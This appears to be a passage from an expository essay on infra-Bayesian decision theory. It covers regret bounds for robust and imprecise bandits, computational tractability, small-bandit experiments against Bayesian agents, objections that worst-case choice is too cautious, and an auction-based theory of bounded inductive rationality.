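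Critics object that this builds the answer into the model, because one could have crossed out the wrong predictions by hand. Kosoy answers that later versions of the theory don't need the infinite reward, since they allow the measure to be zero when the prediction is wrong. She thinks it matters more that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to do well in repeated problems of this kind, while a standard learning agent can fail to find the best policy. The method still fails in some versions of the problem where the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing and the predictor never errs. The agent would then have to follow a plan after an observation that its own model rules out, and Kosoy doubts that one should expect this of any learner.

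The constant b can also depend on the policy, as in a problem known as counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $1,000,000, but only if she would have paid after heads. Although paying seems to be a pure loss once she has seen heads, the policy of paying is worth $499,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The tails branch adds $500,000 to the value of paying, and the $100 payment, weighted by the probability of heads, subtracts $50.

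### Regret against a worst case

Worst-case choice is useful for learning only if the agent can find out which of her models are true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines success for an agent who, in each of T rounds, chooses an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For each action a, a model M gives a convex set M(a) of probability measures over outcomes. The environment obeys M if the outcome's true distribution always belongs to the set for the chosen action. That distribution may be a different member of the set each time, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

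The value of the model is the best worst case,

V = max over actions a of (min over μ in M(a) of the expected reward),

and the agent's regret against M is

T × V − her expected total reward,

in the least favourable environment that obeys M. A class of models is learnable if one agent has regret that grows more slowly than T against every model in it. Her average reward then eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to the value of the true model, although nobody tells her which one it is.

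If several models are true, the bound holds for each, so she does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. In the odd-number example, she has no regret against the rule "odd" if she always takes the safe option. If the list also contains the true rule "always 1", which has a value of 1, she has to learn to take the gamble.

Appel and Kosoy compare the agent only with what the true model guarantees. This is a weaker standard than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. They mention an earlier proof that, for some problems with incomplete models, regret by the usual standard has a lower bound that grows exponentially with episode length. Their weaker standard avoids this bound.

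### How fast an agent can learn

The simplest problems of this kind are bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and sees only that arm's outcome. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) covers models that put linear constraints on the average outcome. For example, an outcome might consist of two measurements, where the model fixes the average of the first for each arm and leaves the second open. Regret over T rounds in this setting grows in proportion to √T, which is about 0.01 per round when T is 10,000, ignoring constants.

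Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to general classes of models. Their agent balances earning nearly as much as the models guarantee against gathering evidence that distinguishes between the models. They measure how much these aims conflict for a given class using the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had developed for complete hypotheses. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power less than 1.

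Appel and Kosoy make two changes to handle incomplete models. First, they measure distance in one direction only, from the forecast to the model. If the agent's current forecast lies inside a model's set, no outcome she expects can count against that model, even if the set also contains very different measures. Second, they add a guarantee that her forecasts do not keep overestimating what her actions earn. This addresses the problem of the arbitrary price. An accurate forecast cannot remain too optimistic when the hypotheses are complete, but with incomplete models a forecast can lie inside every true model and still be too optimistic about rewards, like the forecast of 0.9 for a number that never comes up. The agent uses an algorithm that imitates a prediction market to guarantee both that her forecasts are accurate and that they do not stay too optimistic.

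For linear bandits, this improved the dependence of the bound on the dimension Z of the class of models from Z² to Z. Appel and Kosoy also considered problems with S states and A actions, played in T episodes of H steps. Their regret bound is of order

H × √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with H² × ∛(SAT²) in earlier work. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it is smaller after about 40 episodes, if one ignores constants. With 100 states, that takes about 400 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, so it shows what an agent could learn from the data if she had unlimited time to calculate.

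### Learning in a reasonable time

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case where the calculation is feasible. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space, the reward is linear, and each model fixes some linear relations between the arm and the average outcome. Another condition excludes models whose constraints are nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. For this class, they give a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the square root, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this limit was already known.

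A simpler version of their method shows why it works. The learner plays the same arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. She keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome she considers possible, and picks the arm with the best worst case inside it. This is optimistic, because the true model may allow worse outcomes she hasn't seen yet. If the average stays inside the ellipsoid, she has earned roughly what she hoped for. If it falls outside, she may have lost up to n, but she enlarges the ellipsoid to include the new point.

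Each enlargement increases the volume by a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. The total regret is about n log n for the blocks with surprises and T/√n for the others. Choosing n = T^(2/3) makes the total about T^(2/3), or 0.046 per round over 10,000 rounds. The learner may never discover everything the model allows, but she loses nothing by missing outcomes that never occur. To reduce the regret to √T, Kosoy and Pathak end each block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough, instead of always waiting for n rounds. They disclose that the language model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement.

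Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite set) instead of a ball, letting the arms form a general polytope, or making the constraints slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true model. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning the model is hard. So an agent with an incomplete model doesn't need to describe the whole world, but its calculations can still be too difficult.

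### Experiments with small bandits

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the extreme points of its set of measures, because the lowest value always occurs at one of them. As a check, they ran it with a single measure on four two-armed bandits, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

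In another test, one arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round, for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent had a prior concentrated on one corner of the allowed region, and some of them chose the first arm, which guaranteed only 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior as well as the intervals, not that Bayesians choose badly.

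Another experiment used Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right with probability α. Taking only the opaque box is best if α is above 0.55, and the agent did so. It knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that compared policies by expected reward in the same model would have done equally well.

In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which, but none to whether the world was risky.

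| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesians in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. A Bayesian strategy that explores at random in proportion to its beliefs did only slightly better when given the wrong prior, with a median regret of 595.2.

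The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of disaster. If so, each pull adds an average of 9.6 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once and the misinformed Bayesian about 64 times. In the safe worlds, choosing the worse arm adds 0.4 per round, so the infra-Bayesian agent chose it in about 99 of 100 rounds. It had learned which arm gave the higher reward and avoided that arm in case it was trapped.

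The misinformed Bayesian's prior was also quite extreme. With the same numbers, if the world is risky with probability r, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10r, which is below the other arm's 0.3 when r exceeds 4%. A Bayesian who knew which arm had the higher reward and gave the risk a probability of 5% would have behaved as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment is good evidence that worst-case choice protects against a badly wrong prior, but it does not show that a sensible Bayesian needs that protection. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

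### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics are suspicious of choosing policies by their worst outcomes, because a meteor might strike in the next minute and sensible people don't plan their day around that. The prior weights answer part of this objection, since a model in which every option has the same worst case doesn't affect the agent's choice. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.95 to an ordinary model, in which two options have worst cases of 0.6 and 0.5, and a weight of 0.05 to a model in which anything can happen. Both options have a worst case of 0 in the second model, so their totals are 0.57 and 0.475, and she chooses the first option, as she would have without the second model.

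Another worry is that an agent who understands most of physics, but not how one particular particle behaves, will treat that particle as an enemy and take extreme measures against it. Kosoy again replies that the agent doesn't begin with complete uncertainty about the particle. The agent has many models with different weights, some of which predict the particle's behaviour, and assumes the worst only about what none of those models can help it learn.

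These replies work only if the agent puts the right uncertainties between models rather than inside one. In the trap experiment, Aryal and colleagues put the safe and the risky worlds inside the same model, so the agent kept choosing the worse arm even when 99% of the worlds were safe. If they had split these worlds into two weighted models, the agent would have been less cautious, but it would have needed a prior for the risk, as a Bayesian does. The theory doesn't determine which uncertainties should get weights. So the charge of excessive caution seems to me mainly to show that the agent's designer still has to make this judgement, rather than to refute worst-case choice.

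A critical review of the theory in 2023 raised the more basic complaint that it had many definitions but few results, and that one could prove little about infra-Bayesian agents that one couldn't also prove about Bayesian ones. Regret bounds for bandits and for problems with states have since resolved much of this complaint. The reviewer's other complaints are stronger. Learning can still be very slow when the agent must consider a wide range of models. And an agent can learn about an irreversible danger only by risking it, a difficulty that incomplete models were not meant to solve. The regret bounds avoid this difficulty because they apply to separate rounds or episodes, where no mistake has permanent consequences.

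Another objection applies to an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which utility depends on which computations the universe runs. Its mathematics doesn't allow any computation to have a negative value, so an agent could not regard suffering as worse than nothing. Kosoy accepts that this is a serious problem. One partial reply is that in a finite universe, anything that contains suffering takes up room that something valuable could have used. That would give the agent a reason to avoid suffering, unless suffering was a quick way to get more of what she values.

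### Hypotheses that recommend an option and promise a reward

An agent can also use incomplete hypotheses without evaluating options by their worst case. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent who faces a new set of options in every round, chooses one and estimates her reward. A hypothesis only recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. It gives no probabilities and no information about the other options, so it resembles the claim in Kosoy's early proposal that a certain policy earns at least 0.7 a day.

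A rational agent in this sense must meet two requirements. In the long run, her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than she estimates, she must keep testing it by following its recommendation. She may keep rejecting it only if the total amount by which the rewards in these tests fall short of its predictions grows without limit.

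An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as her estimate of the reward. She deducts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward she received. Suppose one hypothesis promises 0.8 and recommends an option that yields 0.9. It gains 0.1 every time it wins. Another promises 0.95 for an option that yields only 0.2. If it starts with a balance of 2, it loses 0.75 in each of its first two wins and has 0.5 left, which is too little to outbid the first hypothesis's 0.8.

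Small additional allowances give every hypothesis further chances, in case it was unlucky or the world changes. The agent's total estimates can exceed her total rewards by no more than the hypotheses have lost, and the hypotheses can't lose more than their allowances. If the total allowance grows more slowly than the number of rounds, her average overestimate tends to zero.

This deals with both problems that the market's forecast left open. The agent learns about untried options because a hypothesis that promises enough will win the auction and be tested. An arbitrary price can't mislead her forever, because each promise concerns the reward for an option she will take, and she finds out at once whether it was kept. She also doesn't need to imagine the worst outcome that a model permits. If following a hypothesis on her list reliably yields the reward it promises, her long-run average reward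 will be at least as high as its average promise.

The guarantee is weaker than a regret bound in some respects. It holds only in the limit and does not protect against a single disastrous test. It also depends only on the reward from each recommendation in the same round, so a hypothesis gets no credit for recommending a sacrifice that increases later rewards. An infra-Bayesian agent can plan such a sacrifice, but only with a model of how its present actions affect its later rewards.
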